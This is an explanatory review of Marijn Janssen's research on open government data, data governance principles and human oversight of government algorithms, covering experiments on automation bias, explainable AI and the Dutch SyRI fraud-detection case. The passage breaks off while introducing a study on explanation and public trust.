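# Marijn Janssen on accountable algorithmic decision-making in government

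## How did Janssen get from open data to the data behind government AI?

Marijn Janssen is a professor of ICT and governance at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where he heads the Engineering Systems and Services department, according to the AMS Institute's profile page, *Marijn Janssen*. He studies how governments organise their data and digital systems, and his focus has shifted with the technology, from open data to big data to artificial intelligence. A biography from the electronic governance conference series ICEGOV, also titled *Marijn Janssen*, lists him as co-editor-in-chief of *Government Information Quarterly*, a journal that has published several of his papers as well as work by peers with different views. He usually writes with co-authors, so the positions in his papers are also theirs.

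Much of this work concerns algorithmic decision-making, meaning decisions that software makes alone or that an official makes after receiving a recommendation from software. Governments can build such software in two quite different ways.

Suppose a homeowner asks the municipality for permission to build a shed. With business rules, people translate the legislation into explicit if-then statements, such as "if the shed is under three metres tall and at least a metre from the neighbour's fence, and the house is not a listed monument, then grant the permit." (The thresholds are invented.) If the homeowner complains about a refusal, an official can read the rules and point to the condition that the application failed.

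With machine learning, nobody writes those statements. Developers give the software several thousand old applications and the officials' decisions on them, and it adjusts its internal parameters until its output closely matches those decisions. It then uses the patterns it found to score new applications. This can help with questions that no one knows how to put into rules, such as which sheds are likely to cause a quarrel with the neighbours. But an official who has to explain a refusal has only a score to show, and if past officials were stricter in one district than in another, the software will probably repeat that difference.

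If the municipality's records give the wrong size for the plot, both kinds of software will base a decision on the wrong size. Much of Janssen's work is about where the data come from and who answers for the result when the data are wrong.

### The myths of open data

Janssen came to government AI through his work on open government data. Around 2010, public bodies came under pressure to publish their raw data, which advocates said would bring economic growth and better democratic control. In *Benefits, Adoption Barriers and Myths of Open Data and Open Government*, Janssen, Charalabidis and Zuiderwijk (2012) weighed those promises against the obstacles. They defined open data as publicly funded data that are not private or confidential and that anyone may use or pass on.

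They began with the literature, brought nine people together for a group session in June 2011, and then interviewed 14 officials and users of open data. The interviewees came from bodies such as the Dutch ministries of the interior and of economic affairs, the municipality of The Hague and the group Hack de Overheid ("Hack the Government"). The researchers confronted them with the benefits and barriers collected so far, and out of the mismatch they formulated five myths:

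1. Publishing data automatically yields benefits.
2. Governments should publish all information without restriction.
3. Publishing public data is a simple matter.
4. Every citizen can make use of open data.
5. Open data will result in open government.

One interviewee expressed the third myth plainly, hoping that "we can just drop the data and don't have to worry about provenance". Provenance is the record of where data came from and how they changed. Without such a description, users cannot tell what period a dataset covers or whether it suits their purpose. Janssen returned to provenance years later in his work on generative AI.

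The fifth myth, that publishing data opens up a government, matters most for accountability. Publication has this effect only if someone outside finds the right dataset, has the statistical skill to process it, and reaches an interpretation that others would share. Each step can fail, and two competent analysts may draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. The government also has to listen. Janssen and his co-authors draw on systems theory to argue that an organisation that opens itself to its surroundings needs feedback loops to learn from them, and few agencies had any. They also predict, from institutional theory, that new information technology tends to reinforce the way an organisation already works. Several interviewees thought this was happening. One said that agencies published relatively safe data, and that some even hoped nobody would find it in the pile.

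Publishing data can also mislead readers. The interviewees gave the example of secondary schools, where the published data showed scores on easily measured metrics, and readers took those scores as measures of school quality.

This evidence comes from a small group of mostly Dutch insiders, and the authors call the research explorative. It can show that the obstacles exist and that people at the top tended to see the benefits while those who had to do the work saw the trouble, but it can't show how often publication fails. The authors define a myth as something fictional or unproven, and "unproven" fits the fifth one better, since their interviewees thought that transparency sometimes improves trust and accountability and sometimes damages them.

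In the 2012 paper, Janssen and his co-authors asked who is to blame for a wrong result when one body provides the data, another processes them and a third maintains them. That question applies well beyond open data. They doubted that anyone could keep an overview of what happens to published data, but expected society to hold the government responsible anyway.

### Linked data and the price of privacy

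The question becomes harder once agencies start combining datasets. Researchers in this field use the term "big and open linked data" (BOLD) for large datasets, some of them public, that are joined across sources. Joining two individually harmless files can identify a person.

Janssen and van den Hoven (2015), in *Big and Open Linked Data (BOLD) in government*, describe a tension between transparency and privacy, because the same linked data that let citizens watch the government also let the government, or anyone else, analyse how individuals behave. They advise treating transparency and privacy as matters of degree that depend on other factors, rather than as things a system either has or lacks. A government has to balance both with security, safety and openness.

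Anyone publishing a real dataset has to choose how much usefulness to give up for privacy. Vydra and Klievink (2019), in *Techno-optimism and policy-pessimism in the public sector big data debate*, discuss a common privacy standard, k-anonymity. A dataset meets it when every record looks the same as at least k − 1 others on the attributes that could identify a person. With k = 5, each record matches at least four others. The publisher achieves this by coarsening values (an age of 37 becomes "30 to 39") or by deleting unusual records. Coarsening biases the correlations in the data, and deletion removes the people who are unlike the rest. Vydra and Klievink cite research in which even k = 5 could significantly distort analysts' conclusions. With a very large k, the data are perfectly private but useless for analysis.

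Janssen next addressed the problem at the point where governments collect data. Janssen, Matheus and colleagues (2017), in *Transparency-by-design as a foundation for open government*, observed that government databases mix sensitive and harmless fields, so officials must do a lot of manual work before they can publish, which also gives them an excuse not to. They proposed storing the two separately from the start, so that systems can release the harmless fields automatically, with a description of what they mean. They acknowledge that complicated legislation and administration also make a government opaque, which database design cannot fix. Matheus and Janssen (2015), in *Transparency Dimensions of Big and Open Linked Data*, had already described transparency as a process that includes using data as well as disclosing them.

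### Why algorithms are hard to hold to account

Accountability is the duty to answer for what one did or failed to do, and to bear the consequences. In *The challenges and limits of big data algorithms in technocratic governance*, Janssen and Kuk (2016) asked why that duty is so hard to assign to an algorithm. Their editorial relies on argument and reports no experiment.

The argument starts from the observation that algorithms seldom operate on their own. Their behavior depends on how people capture, process and use data every day, and these practices keep changing. In the shed permit example, over one year the supplier updates the software, the land registry changes how it records plots, a new clerk fills in a field that colleagues used to leave blank, and a new council decides that it wants more building. By December, the combination of technology, data, people and policy that produced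 a January refusal no longer exists, so an auditor who opens the system then is examining a different system from the one that produced the refusal.

Such systems can also introduce unintended bias, reinforce old discrimination or favour a political orientation. Janssen and Kuk propose to study them in terms of imperceptibility, materiality and governmentality. Imperceptibility fits their worry that algorithms are becoming more autonomous and less visible, which makes it harder for the public to notice them and check whether they are impartial. The other two terms come from social theory. Scholars generally use materiality to describe how a technology's concrete components, such as file formats, screens and databases, shape what people can do with it. Governmentality is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for the techniques authorities use to steer conduct. If the terms carry their usual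 meanings here, an investigator would ask whether anyone can see the algorithm at work, what it physically consists of, and whose behaviour it directs.

They write that greater openness does "not necessarily improve understanding". Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, similarly argue that an organisation can share all its code and documentation without becoming transparent if the audience cannot follow them. Discrimination is rarely written into the code. It tends to emerge when the software learns from data, so a reviewer of the code may miss it, while someone who wants to game the system may find the code very useful. Kemper and Kolkman conclude that accountability requires a critical audience with both the interest and the ability to question a model. They list Janssen and Kuk among those who call for more transparency, although the editorial contains much the same warning.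 LSE's *Is public accountability possible in algorithmic policymaking?* (2020) adds that even experts who work with a fairly simple model every day may not fully understand it, and recommends having institutions review algorithms rather than pursuing transparency for its own sake.

Vydra and Klievink distinguish a narrative about big data as a technology from a narrative about how politicians and bureaucrats make decisions, and call the extreme forms "techno-optimism" and "policy-pessimism". They cite Janssen and Kuk as examples of the decision-making narrative but do not call them policy-pessimists. They state that the two extremes are a heuristic and should not be used to sort the literature, and that even the more pessimistic authors do not dismiss big data outright. This is true of Janssen and Kuk, whose editorial ends with research directions for harnessing the merits of governing with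 algorithms.

### Thirteen principles for the data behind AI

If opening up the algorithm does not settle who answers for it, another option is to organise everything that surrounds it, as Janssen, Brous and colleagues (2020) set out to do in *Data governance*. They return to the question of blame from 2012 and show how each party can now avoid blame. The organisation that supplies the data can point out that no dataset is ever 100% correct, and can even put this in the terms of use. The organisation that runs the system can blame the data.

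Their answer is data governance, which they define as organisations and their staff setting, applying and monitoring rules and authorities for data and algorithms. These rules and authorities are there to keep the data and algorithms working properly, and to keep someone accountable for them, throughout their life-cycle and across organisational borders. The authors list 13 principles without grouping them, but they can be roughly grouped by purpose as follows.

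| Purpose | Principle | What an organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Stewardship | Data stewards | Appoint people who manage data on behalf of others and answer for them |
| | Separation of concerns | Spread responsibilities so that no single person can misuse the data |
| | Usefulness | Treat data as a valuable asset that algorithmic systems can use |
| Quality | Evaluate data quality and bias | Check data for errors and built-in bias when a system uses them |
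| | Detect changing patterns | When outcomes shift, find the reason and check validity again |
| | Collect data at the source | Gather data where they arise, to know how they came about |
| | Bug bounty | Reward people who spot and report errors |
| Sharing | Need to know | Send an answer to a question instead of a complete dataset |
| | Inform when sharing | Tell people and organisations when government shares data about them |
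| | Data separation | Keep personal and sensitive data apart from the rest |
| | Citizens' control of data | Let people and organisations control their data and check their accuracy |
| | Minimise authorisation | Refuse access to any party that does not need the data |
| | Distributed storage | Store data in several places, so that nobody easily combines them without permission |

The authors use the term "steward" because they find ownership of data hard to determine. They compare it with ownership of the electricity in a house, which the landlord, the tenant, the power company and the government that taxes it could all claim in some sense. A steward works with a base registry, an authoritative file that one organisation maintains and others reuse. An agency that spots an error in the registry reports it to the steward and waits for a response before using the record. The steward investigates,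 corrects the record if necessary and informs the agency.

The authors want organisations that share data to agree on a trusted framework of standards, contracts, access rights, certificates and audits. They compare it to the arrangements that let a mobile phone work on a foreign network. To illustrate "need to know", they describe a service that checks whether a woman may vote. The service should learn only whether she is at least 18, not her age. In this example, the balance between transparency and privacy from 2015 becomes a design decision about a single data field. The separation of sensitive data comes directly from the 2017 editorial.

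The authors acknowledge that some principles conflict, and their framework leaves the balance between them to judgement. A steward who wants to avoid every risk can withhold data, but that makes the data useless and reduces transparency. Putting usefulness first may lead a steward to breach data protection.

On the two kinds of software, the authors write that people should decide on the rules, so that someone can explain how data led to a decision, while AI may improve those rules and derive new ones. This is an argument for "white-box" systems, whose workings a person can inspect. It fits poorly with their remark that most of the systems in question rely on machine learning and are often opaque. As a fallback, they propose regular audits, comparisons of samples with manual decisions, and a right of appeal for the people concerned. They would open data and algorithms to controlled groups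 such as auditors and scientists, partly because full publication could reveal bugs to hackers. This is much more cautious than the automatic publication proposed in 2017, though that proposal concerned data that were safe to release.

### One wrong income record

A hypothetical case shows how the principles would work together. A woman earns €1,900 a month and applies for a housing benefit with an income limit of €2,200. Her employer has mistakenly reported €2,900 to the national income registry. The municipality's system retrieves that figure and prepares a refusal.

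Collecting data at the source does not help, because the error originated there. The first principle in the paper's list, evaluating data quality, should catch it. If the municipality compares the figure with her previous months or with her application form, the extra €1,000 stands out. A check that looks only for impossible values would miss it, since €2,900 is an ordinary income. Once someone notices the discrepancy, the municipality reports it to the registry's steward and postpones the decision. The steward corrects the record, and every agency that uses the registry then gets the right figure.

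If the check fails, the next safeguard is the duty to inform, which is possibly a better one because the applicant knows what she earns. Once the government tells her that the registry has shared her income, she can look up the amount and contest it. Detecting changed patterns would not help her, because one refusal does not noticeably change the statistics, but it could reveal a payroll software fault that affected thousands of people. Her last resort is to appeal after the refusal.

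Under a strict reading of "need to know", the municipality would ask only whether her income is below €2,200 and receive a plain "no". That protects her privacy, but no official sees the figure that looks wrong. She also goes without the benefit for as long as the investigation takes, and the authors set no deadline for the steward.

### Better data and better decisions

The income case is a friendly one for the framework, because everyone involved wants the correct number. Van der Voort, Klievink and colleagues (2019), in *Rationality and politics of algorithms*, doubt that this is the normal situation. In the rational view of decision-making, analysts supply information and decision makers use it to choose the best option. In the political view, both groups have interests of their own. The authors studied the contact between analysts and decision makers in two cases. They found that big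 data gave both sides opportunities to do their work better and also opportunities to pursue their own ends, so that better work on each side did not have to add up to a better decision. Two cases cannot show how common this is. They are enough to show that it happens, and none of the 13 principles deals with an official who has accurate data and uses them selectively. (This is criticism from close by: van der Voort worked at Delft too, and had written with Janssen before.)

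Vydra and Klievink extend the point with the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will reoffend. Critics argued that, among people who did not reoffend, it gave Black people higher risk scores than white people. Its makers defended it on technical grounds. The dispute involved two ideas of fairness. The first is that a given score should correspond to the same rate of reoffending in every group. The second is that people who go on to reoffend should have the same average score whichever group they belong to, and likewise for those who do not. When the groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, a system can almost never satisfy both. An agency that follows the principle "evaluate data quality and bias" therefore has to decide first what counts as bias. Vydra and Klievink call that a political choice, and a data steward seems to have no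 particular authority to make it.

The 2020 paper does not test the framework in use. Université Laval's *La gouvernance des données de l'intelligence artificielle*, a summary by a research chair on digital public administration, classes the paper as a conceptual article. Janssen, Brous and colleagues write that there are hardly any good practices for adopting data governance in algorithmic systems. They cite studies that associate data governance with success and better performance, but those studies predate the framework, so they don't show whether its 13 principles help.

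Researchers could test the principles without much difficulty by planting known errors in a copy of a registry, having some offices follow the principles while others keep their usual routine, and counting how many errors reach a decision and how long corrections take. Much would depend on the staff, because the reporting procedure starts only when someone in the receiving office notices that a record is wrong. In the same year, Janssen and other colleagues ran an experiment on how well officials notice mistakes.

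## Can officials catch an algorithm's mistakes?

The housing benefit applicant needed an official who noticed that €2,900 looked wrong. Governments rely heavily on this kind of attention when they let software suggest a decision, leave the final choice to a person, and expect that person to stop bad suggestions. Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) tested how well people do this in *Will Algorithms Blind People?* For their test, they chose Dutch applications for asylum and residence permits, which are sensitive and often need human judgement. The Dutch immigration service had used an automated system for such decisions since 2010 and had published a lot about it.

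### Thirty immigration cases

The researchers wrote realistic case descriptions, with details such as the applicant's country of origin, age, profession, income and reasons for coming. They used only cases whose outcome nobody contested, so that each had a correct answer under the law. From these they built two systems, one with business rules and one with machine learning.

The researchers then deliberately introduced errors into both systems. They added exceptions that no rule covered, applied rules that did not suit the context, trained the machine-learning system partly on skewed data, and fed in some wrong facts. The resulting mistakes ranged from obvious to subtle, and half of each system's suggestions were wrong.

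Participants first received instructions and the applicable legislation. They then had to grant or reject 30 applications, which came in random order and with one of three kinds of support:

- No suggestion, only the case itself.
- A suggestion from the business rules. Participants could look up the rules and the input data behind it.
- A suggestion from machine learning, with an estimate of how certain it was.

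The participants got no feedback along the way, and nobody told them how often the systems were right. They also could not postpone a decision or ask for more information, which some found so annoying that they quit. Those who finished took between 20 and 75 minutes.

The researchers could not find enough decision makers at the immigration service, so most participants were students in master's programmes that prepare people for government work. A few civil servants also took part. Their results looked similar, but there were too few of them for a statistical comparison. The study counted participants as "experienced" if they had applied for a Dutch residence permit themselves, which included the international students. This gave them knowledge of the procedure but not practice in judging applications.

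These are the average numbers of correct decisions out of 30:

| Participants | No support | Machine learning | Business rules | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 | 22.89 |
| Experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 | 26.21 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 | 24.55 |

Participants did better with either system than without one, and they did best with business rules. Experience mattered more than software, since experienced participants with no support scored higher (25.20) than inexperienced participants who had the rules (24.33).

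Janssen and colleagues conclude that people find more mistakes when they can follow the reasoning behind a suggestion, but that being able to follow it is not enough. They advise governments to train decision makers, to use algorithms only for suitable decisions and handle exceptions by hand, and to involve more than one person. They also advise agencies that already use business rules to be reluctant to replace them with machine learning.

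The paper contradicts itself on the evidence for its advice about a second person. It bases the advice on the statement that no participant caught every mistake, but it also reports that a small portion of participants got every decision right. Its finding that no single case had mostly wrong answers supports the advice better, because a colleague can help if people make mistakes on different cases. With business rules, participants got about 14% of decisions wrong. If two people erred independently at that rate, both would be wrong in only 2% of cases, and they would disagree in about 24%, which someone would then have to sort out (own calculation). That is the best case, since hard applications are probably hard for both.

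### What the scores can show

A participant who accepted every suggestion would have scored 15, so participants could not have reached these averages by following the algorithm blindly. The scores also allow a rough estimate of how many wrong suggestions people caught, which the paper does not report. If participants with business rules accepted all 15 correct suggestions, they must have rejected an average of 10.8 of the 15 wrong ones to reach their average score of 25.80. If they rejected some correct suggestions, they must have rejected even more wrong ones to get the same score. So participants on average caught at least 72% of the wrong suggestions with business rules and at least 64% with machine learning (own calculation), a much better result than the paper's title suggests.

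The reason the systems helped at all is less clear. On a yes-or-no question, advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, at least if the errors fall evenly on grants and refusals. Something other than the suggestions must have produced the gain. The business rules probably helped by giving participants the law in a handier form, next to the input data. With machine learning, the certainty estimate may have been lower for the wrong suggestions, or a surprising suggestion may have made people read the case again. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

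This also weakens the comparison between the two systems. Janssen and colleagues treat business rules as the transparent algorithm and machine learning as the opaque one, and attribute the difference to explainability. But the systems differed in what they showed on screen and in where their mistakes came from. A rule that plainly doesn't fit the applicant may be easier to spot than a faulty pattern in old data, with or without an explanation. A cleaner test would use one machine-learning system and show its explanations to only half the participants.

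The paper's statistics also have problems. It uses analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the ordinary variation among people in the same group. The ratio of the two is called F, and a large F means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences. The paper reports an F of 421.42 for experience and 86.42 for the type of support, which is implausibly high for scores that vary this much. Its table shows that these values come from dividing by the interaction mean square (1.18). For a fixed set of conditions like this one, the correct divisor is the within-group mean square (8.33), which gives F values of about 59.6 and 12.2 (own calculation). Both are still clearly significant, so the main results hold.

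The advantage of business rules over machine learning is less certain. It comes to 1.15 points, with a t value of about 2.2 and a p value of about .03 (own calculation). That would be significant if it were the only comparison, but there are three pairs of conditions to compare, and the common Bonferroni correction then requires a p value below about .017. The result fails that test but would pass less strict corrections. It therefore seems borderline, and the advice to keep rule-based systems is based on it.

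The abstract also suggests that explainable AI works in combination with experience, but the data show only that business rules and experience were each associated with better scores. Scores were higher with business rules than with machine learning by 1.20 points among inexperienced participants and 1.10 among experienced ones, and the interaction was not significant (p = .868).

The paper does not make clear how many people took part. It lists 180 observations, 30 for each combination of experience and support, but parts of the description suggest that the same participants worked with all three types of support. If so, there were only 60 people, and the analysis overstates the evidence about experience. The evidence about the types of support could then be stronger than it looks, because each person's results could be compared across all three.

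### Do people defer to machines?

The experiment grew out of a concern about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows that it is wrong. Psychologists have documented this bias in aviation and health care. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, looked for it in government with three much larger experiments, also in the Netherlands.

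Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation. Half of the participants learned that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half learned that human consultants had. If people defer to machines in particular, they should dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher more often when the score comes from an algorithm.

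The three studies did not show that people follow an algorithm's score more often than one from consultants. In the first, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% the consultants'. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%, a difference that chance can easily explain. In the third, 1,345 civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultants (4.8% against 8.6%).

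Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In some versions of the task, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname. In the second study, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent dismissed her, compared with 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch name. This pattern is worrying for anyone who counts on officials to correct a discriminatory system, because they would be least likely to step in when its advice matches a stereotype.

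The evidence for selective adherence is thin, however. The result is significant only in the preregistered one-sided test (p = .042, or .083 two-sided). Most of the gap came from the human consultants' advice, where the share rose from 6.2% to 12.9%. With the algorithm's advice, it rose from 10.6% to 11.6%. The difference between those two increases could be due to chance, so the study cannot rule out selective adherence to algorithms, but it offers little direct support for it.

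Among the civil servants the pattern reversed, and they dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name less often (5.0% against 8.3%). They answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm with nationality as a risk factor and wrongly accused many families of fraud. The authors think the scandal had made officials more alert, though it is not known how long such alertness lasts. They also suggest that the participants, whom a government-linked panel had invited, may have given the answers that looked best. The reluctance to follow the algorithm was not significant among civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, which fits the first explanation.

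These studies are narrower than the immigration experiment. They can show whether people trust a machine more than a human adviser, but not whether people catch mistakes, because the task has no correct answer. Participants read that the score was 95% accurate, and if they believed this, overruling it may often have been a mistake. The conflicting evaluation also appeared right next to the score, whereas a busy official has to look for it.

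Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, used a more realistic setting. They asked 124 Dutch police officers to help close off the area around a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two locations. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to work out which location would fit an officer's professional judgement. For the robbery, it was the one by the motorway, because cash machine robbers usually flee in fast cars. Some officers also got a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation.

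Officers trusted recommendations more when these matched their own judgement, and the explanations had no significant effect. The paper's claim that officers only trust advice that confirms what they already thought goes further than its data. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was about 5.3 for matching advice and between 4.7 and 5.0 for contrary advice, which is still above the midpoint.

An earlier analysis of the same data, however, found signs of automation bias in one of the three scenarios. Selten's (2021) master's thesis, *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms*, included a control group that received no recommendation. The later article left this group out. In the stabbing scenario, the control group had a clear preference, and only 8% chose the less obvious location. When the system recommended that location without an explanation, officers chose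 it significantly more often. Across all three scenarios together, contrary advice had no significant effect.

Together, these studies suggest that people are unlikely to defer completely to an algorithm, at least when it is new to them. Both groups of researchers warn that this could change. Pilots learned to rely on their instruments because the instruments were nearly always right, and officials who work with a good system for years may come to rely on it in the same way.

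### Explanations can also persuade

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, ran an experiment close to the cleaner test described above. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of twelve used cars was priced above or below $15,000. Participants made a first judgement, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. About half also saw which features of the car had counted towards the AI's answer. As in the immigration experiment, the researchers had altered the system so that it was right half the time.

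Over the twelve tasks, participants switched from a correct first judgement to a wrong AI answer about once on average (0.995 times), and used the AI's advice to correct a mistake 0.6 times. Following the advice therefore left them slightly worse off, which is roughly what one would expect if the advice were worthless. This supports the view that the gains in the immigration experiment came from something other than the AI's suggestions.

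Matschak and colleagues then modelled why people followed wrong answers. Participants who found the AI more transparent were less likely to do so, other things being equal (a coefficient of −0.255). But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both views were associated with following wrong answers more often (+0.211 and +0.217). The three figures sum to +0.173, so in this model people who feel they understand a system follow more of its wrong answers overall.

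This is a plausible mechanism, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but only measured the feeling of transparency, using a questionnaire after the tasks. Someone who had followed the AI several times may have rated it as clear and competent because they had followed it. The explanations correlated only weakly with following wrong answers (0.105), which is not significant with 200 people (own calculation). Guessing car prices in an online panel is also very different from deciding on an asylum request. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that adding explanations to a machine-learning system would bring it level with business rules.

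Matschak and colleagues propose, among other safeguards, requiring people to record their own judgement before they see the explanation. This would be easy to adopt in a government office. It would also make a second reviewer more useful, because two officials who both read the same suggestion first are likely to share its mistakes.

### Should oversight depend on officials at all?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, draws a more radical conclusion. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made entirely by software, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them depend on people being able to check the algorithms, and Green argues from the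 research that people mostly cannot. He adds that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and for agencies and suppliers to avoid blame afterwards.

The policies have only become more popular. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States. Green was still making the point in 2025 about the people who review bans on Gmail accounts, explaining that they have many cases and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

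The immigration experiment is weaker evidence against Green than it first seems. Participants caught most of the wrong suggestions, but half of all the suggestions were wrong, and an agency would hardly keep a system like that. As an invented example, say a system handles 1,000 applications and gets 20 of them wrong. An official catches 14 of the 20, about the rate in the experiment. She also overrules 5% of the 980 correct suggestions, because she misreads a file or trusts a hunch, and that adds 49 new errors. The agency ends up with 55 wrong decisions instead of 20. An official who seldom overrules correct suggestions would be a real help. The outcome depends on how well she can tell good suggestions from bad ones when the bad ones are rare, which the experiment did not test.

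Janssen and colleagues partly agree with Green about the problem. They found that people miss mistakes even when they can trace the algorithm's reasoning, and they warn that not every decision suits an algorithm. Most of their remedies would improve the human check, through training, a second person checking and software that people can read. Green wants to stop treating that check as the main protection. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

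The two approaches are compatible in practice. An agency that had to produce the evidence Green requires could repeat the immigration experiment with its own officials and software, at a realistic error rate and with the option to ask for more information. It could test training and second reviewers in the same way, counting how many correct suggestions people overrule as well as how many wrong ones they catch. The approaches differ on what happens if the officials do badly. Green would not let the agency use their oversight to justify going ahead, whereas Janssen and his co-authors offer advice that an agency is free to ignore.

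## Does explaining an algorithm make the public accept its decisions?

The participants in the immigration experiment did somewhat better when they could read the rules behind a suggestion. But they had no stake in the outcome, and every case had a correct answer. In real life, an explanation also has to satisfy applicants the government rejected and voters who disagree about how strict it should be.

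In *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022) argue that explaining an algorithm will often fail to make the public accept its decisions. They define explainable AI (XAI) by its effect, as "the extent to which AI outcomes are insightful for the general public", whereas the term usually refers to methods meant to make an AI system's outcomes understandable to people. An explanation that satisfies a data scientist but confuses everyone else would fail by their definition.

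Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Governments hope that explanations will lead people to understand decisions, and so to trust and accept them.
2. For machine learning, nobody can yet give the public an explanation that is simple, complete and unambiguous.
3. Governments often use machine learning for decisions that affect people heavily and divide them politically, because such decisions are hard to automate in any other way.
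4. People who dislike a decision have a motive to reject the explanation, and its flaws give them arguments.
5. Better explanation techniques alone will therefore not make the public accept these decisions.

### Why good explanations are hard to give

Explainable AI (XAI) began with expert systems, which worked much like business rules and could justify a diagnosis by listing the rules they had applied. With machine learning, developers can build a simpler model that imitates the system and explain that model instead, but the simplification may be wrong. De Bruijn and his co-authors describe seven challenges in four groups.

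Most people lack the expertise to judge from an explanation whether an algorithm's decision was fair. Different people also need different explanations. A general description of a system doesn't tell a defendant why she got a high score, and an explanation of her score doesn't show how the system affects thousands of other people.

Anyone who explains a model in plain language has to leave things out, and another expert with different politics might leave out different things. The explanation may also be untrue, because a causal story can fit the results even though the system computed them in another way. Only regular audits can check this.

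Algorithmic systems are also hard to explain because they keep changing, as Janssen and Kuk had pointed out in 2016. An explanation may soon be obsolete, and even experts may not know exactly what changed. A decision can also depend on a chain of data sources and algorithms that influence one another.

The remaining challenge is that governments use algorithms on "wicked" problems, where people dispute both the facts and the standards for a good solution. For example, people may disagree about how many honest claimants a city may investigate to catch one fraudster. An algorithm gives one answer where several are defensible. The paper concludes that it is by definition impossible to explain something ambiguous, which goes too far. An official could explain that a system ranks claimants by missed appointments, and a claimant could understand this perfectly and still find it outrageous. She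 would be rejecting the justification (why the result is right), not the explanation (how the system reached it). Better techniques may ease the other six challenges, but they won't settle disagreements about whether a result is justified.

### When people distrust even a good explanation

De Bruijn and colleagues expect the public's response to an explanation to depend on how politically contested the decision is and how heavily it affects people.

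| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Little conflict** | People hardly care, and simple rules will usually do | People accept decisions fairly easily, but someone who is refused may make it a political issue |
| **Much conflict** | People suspect even small decisions, which start to look important | People distrust the explanation, whatever its quality |

In the bottom right cell, critics look for weaknesses in the explanation, and they will almost certainly find some because of the seven challenges.

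The grid is hard to test because decisions can move between cells. The authors place all three of their cases in the bottom right cell but say that the cases may have started in other cells. One can therefore classify an important decision after the fact, as not politicised if the public accepted it or as having become politicised if the public rejected it. A fair test would rate the level of conflict before the government publishes its explanation.

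### SyRI and the missing explanation

Their main Dutch example is SyRI (System Risk Indication), which the government used to detect possible benefit, allowance and tax fraud. It linked files from several public bodies on matters such as work, debts, education and health insurance, compared them with a risk model, and produced reports on people who might deserve investigation. Wieringa (2023), in *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, counts five projects in four municipalities between 2015 and 2019, all in what the state called "problem neighbourhoods". The team in Eindhoven had to work around the system, partly because of bad data, and Capelle aan den IJssel pursued none of the leads it produced.

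De Bruijn and colleagues present SyRI as partly explainable but still contested by society. In practice, the government explained very little. A coalition of civil society groups requested documents, received some, and complained that they hardly explained how the system worked. In 2018, the responsible state secretary rejected a parliamentary motion to make SyRI transparent.

When the coalition sued, the state described SyRI in court as a simple decision tree that compared existing data. It withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew them. The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not check the state's description. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data and did not require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them. Such a report could stay in a register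 for two years.

OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* recounts that the judges accepted fighting fraud as a "pressing social need". But they ruled that the legislation did not balance this need fairly against the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, calls the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The ruling stripped the legislation of its binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

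We therefore can't tell from SyRI how the public would have reacted to a good explanation. It illustrates a narrower point from the list of challenges, that an explanation is worth little if nobody can verify it.

The other two cases have a similar gap, because the paper describes no good explanation that the public received and rejected. In Britain, software sorted visa applications by how much scrutiny they needed, and critics feared "speedy boarding for white people". In the United States, judges received risk scores like those COMPAS produces, from a commercial product whose algorithm the public could not inspect. All three cases were also chosen because explanation had failed, so they can illustrate the argument but cannot show how often it holds.

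### Experiments on explanation and trust

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested the effect of explanations directly. According to Open Government Partnership's literature review *State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency* (2023), a representative sample of 897 Dutch people read two hypothetical scenarios. In one, the government refused a visa because the applicant had visited a "suspect country". In the other, it had to decide whether to search a house for welfare fraud. Grimmelikhuijsen tested two kinds of transparency separately: accessibility, which means outsiders can inspect the algorithm, and explainability, which means people learn the reasons for its output.

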